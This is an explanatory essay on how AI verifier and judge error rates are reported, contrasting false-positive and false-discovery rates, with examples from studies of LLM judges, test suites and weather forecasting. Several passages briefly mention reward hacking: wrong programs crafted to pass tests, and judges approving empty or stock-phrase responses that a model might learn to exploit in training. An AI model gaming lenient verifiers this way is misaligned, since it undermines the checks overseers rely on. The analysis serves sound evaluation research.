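Kabir and colleagues provide evidence that programmers miss many of ChatGPT's errors. In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said that logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had made wrong answers seem correct. But the study cannot show how often programmers' trust in ChatGPT is misplaced in ordinary use.

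### A share of the judge's mistakes

Some papers describe a verifier by the kind of mistake it makes most often. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI models as judges of computer-using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating websites and software. Each judge saw a record of what an agent had done and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Human annotators supplied the gold labels for 1,019 records, 440 successes and 579 failures.

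Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, so about 75% of mistakes were false positives. The denominator of this figure is the number of mistakes. Someone who mistook the 75% for a false-positive rate would think the judges accepted three quarters of failed tasks.

The paper gives each judge's "success recall", which is the true-positive rate, and "fail recall", the share of failures that the judge caught. Subtracting fail recall from 100% gives the false-positive rate. With the numbers of successes and failures, readers can calculate the other rates, including the false-discovery rate.

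| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate | Wrong approvals as a share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 14% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 21% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 30% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o have nearly the same figure in the last column, although GPT-4o accepted failed tasks more than one and a half times as often. A judge that made one mistake in 1,019 verdicts would score 100% in this column if that mistake was accepting a failed task. The column can't show how much to trust an acceptance, but it helps in deciding which kind of mistake to work on first, and Sun and colleagues use it this way when they recommend making judges less lenient.

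The study also includes a harder set of 284 records, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, in which the researchers deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 60 of the 86 successes and 60 of the 198 failures, so half of its acceptances were wrong, compared with 14% on the full set. Part of this increase comes from the larger share of failures. If the share of failures had been the same as in the full set, the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on the harder records would have made 36% of its acceptances wrong. That is still well above 14%, so the judge also does worse on harder records.

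The choice of mix also makes overall accuracy misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 69.7% of the gold labels in the harder set, the highest figure of any judge, but a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well.

### Comparing rates in a survey

Surveys collect figures from many papers, so their readers are especially likely to compare rates with different denominators. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the chance that a verifier rewards an incorrect response, but many of the figures they collect from other studies have different denominators, as these examples show.

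| Figure in the survey | Divides by |
|---|---|
| A language model used as a verifier had 33.6% false positives on MATH-500 | Wrong answers, by the survey's definition |
| Rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics | Approved answers |
| 38.5% of answers that a checker had rejected were correct | Rejected answers |
| An attacker found a wrong program that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks | Tasks |
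| Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of responses made up of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase | Responses that were all wrong by design |
| The original MBPP tests accepted 15.30% of samples that extended tests reject | Unclear |

The top two rows report different rates. The rule-based checkers' precision of 0.99 means a false-discovery rate of 1%, while the language model's 33.6% is a false-positive rate. The language model also rejected 16.2% of correct answers, so its true-positive rate was 83.8%. If 90% of the answers were correct, its false-discovery rate would be 4.3%. With the same share of correct answers, a rule-based checker with a precision of 0.99 and a true-positive rate of 90% could be approving 8% of wrong answers. The rule-based checkers still look stricter, but by a factor of about four rather than the 34 you get from comparing 1% with 33.6%.

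The 28.5% depends partly on how hard the attacker tried. In a single attempt, the attacker succeeded on 18.4% of tasks. A set of tests counts toward the figure if it accepts even one wrong program, so the figure can be high even when the tests reject almost every wrong program a model would normally write. It measures the share of tasks someone could exploit and can't be converted into a false-positive rate or a false-discovery rate.

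The 80.6% is a false-positive rate calculated only on responses that contained no answer. It is a warning about what a model might learn to do in training, but it doesn't measure how often the judge approves ordinary mistakes.

The wording of the MBPP figure allows two readings. The original tests may have accepted 15.30% of the samples that failed the extended tests, which would be a false-positive rate. Alternatively, 15.30% of all samples may have passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. In that case, if half of all samples failed the extended tests, the false-positive rate would be 30.6%. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were actually wrong. Readers would have to check the original study before using the number.

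Gupta and Joshi say they compare the direction of verifiers' errors and the general effect on training, not the size of effects, because the studies differ so much. The figures they collect are good evidence that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers and that language models tend to accept wrong ones, but the percentages are not a sound basis for ranking verifiers.

### Different names for the same rate

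Several fields have their own names for the two rates, and some of the names are almost identical. In weather forecasting, the false alarm rate is the share of occasions without a storm on which forecasters issued a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no storm followed. Suppose storms occur on 50 days out of 1,000, and forecasters issue warnings on 80 days, 40 of which have no storm. The false alarm rate is 40 of 950, or about 4%, while the false alarm ratio is 40 of 80, or 50%. Barnes and colleagues published a correction in 2009, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, because they had confused the two terms in one of their earlier articles.

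A writer can also change terms from one paper to the next. In 2014, the pharmacologist David Colquhoun used "false discovery rate" for the probability that a statistically significant result is a fluke. In 2017, he renamed it the "false positive risk" to avoid confusion with the false discovery rate in multiple testing. But the new name has the same initials as the false-positive rate, so "FPR" can now mean either one.

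| Name | Where it appears | Equivalent for raters |
|---|---|---|
| One minus specificity | Medicine | False-positive rate |
| One minus soundness | Stroebl and colleagues' appendix | False-positive rate |
| One minus fail recall | Sun and colleagues | False-positive rate |
| False alarm rate, or probability of false detection | Weather forecasting | False-positive rate |
| One minus positive predictive value | Medicine | False-discovery rate |
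| False alarm ratio | Weather forecasting | False-discovery rate |
| False positive risk | Colquhoun's later work | False-discovery rate |

These equivalents hold only if approval is the positive verdict. In a study of how well people find bugs, "positive" may mean that someone reported a bug. A false positive is then a correct program that they rejected. By that definition, the imaginary rater's false-positive rate would be 50 of 500, or 10%. The 150 wrong answers that the rater approved would be false negatives, because the rater missed their errors.

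### The least a study should publish

Researchers can spare readers all this work by publishing very little. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies of verifiers report the false-positive and false-negative rates, or Youden's index (J = t − f), on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting the true reward beside the reward used in training. If both rewards are simple passes and fails, their averages are the accuracy and the approval rate. Readers can then recover the false-positive rate even from Youden's index:

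f = A − cJ

For the imaginary rater, this is 0.60 − 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. It works only if all three figures describe the same outputs, and rounding errors carry over into the result. Counts are simpler and safer. For each checkpoint, a study should give at least:

- the four counts: correct outputs approved, correct outputs rejected, wrong outputs approved and wrong outputs rejected
- the sampling rule, including whether the researchers fixed the share of wrong outputs, which tasks they left out and, for a balanced sample, the model's accuracy on its ordinary outputs
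- the false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate, each with its name and its denominator

A study that published the earlier table of hidden exploitation would only have to add the sampling rule and the two denominators.

If raters judged several outputs for each question, the study should also state whether its rates are pooled over all outputs or averaged over questions. The four counts yield only the pooled rates. Releasing the individual verdicts lets other researchers calculate the averages, as well as rates the original researchers never considered. For example, Iyengar could measure how often wrong programs passed the tests because Stroebl and colleagues had released the programs and their test results.
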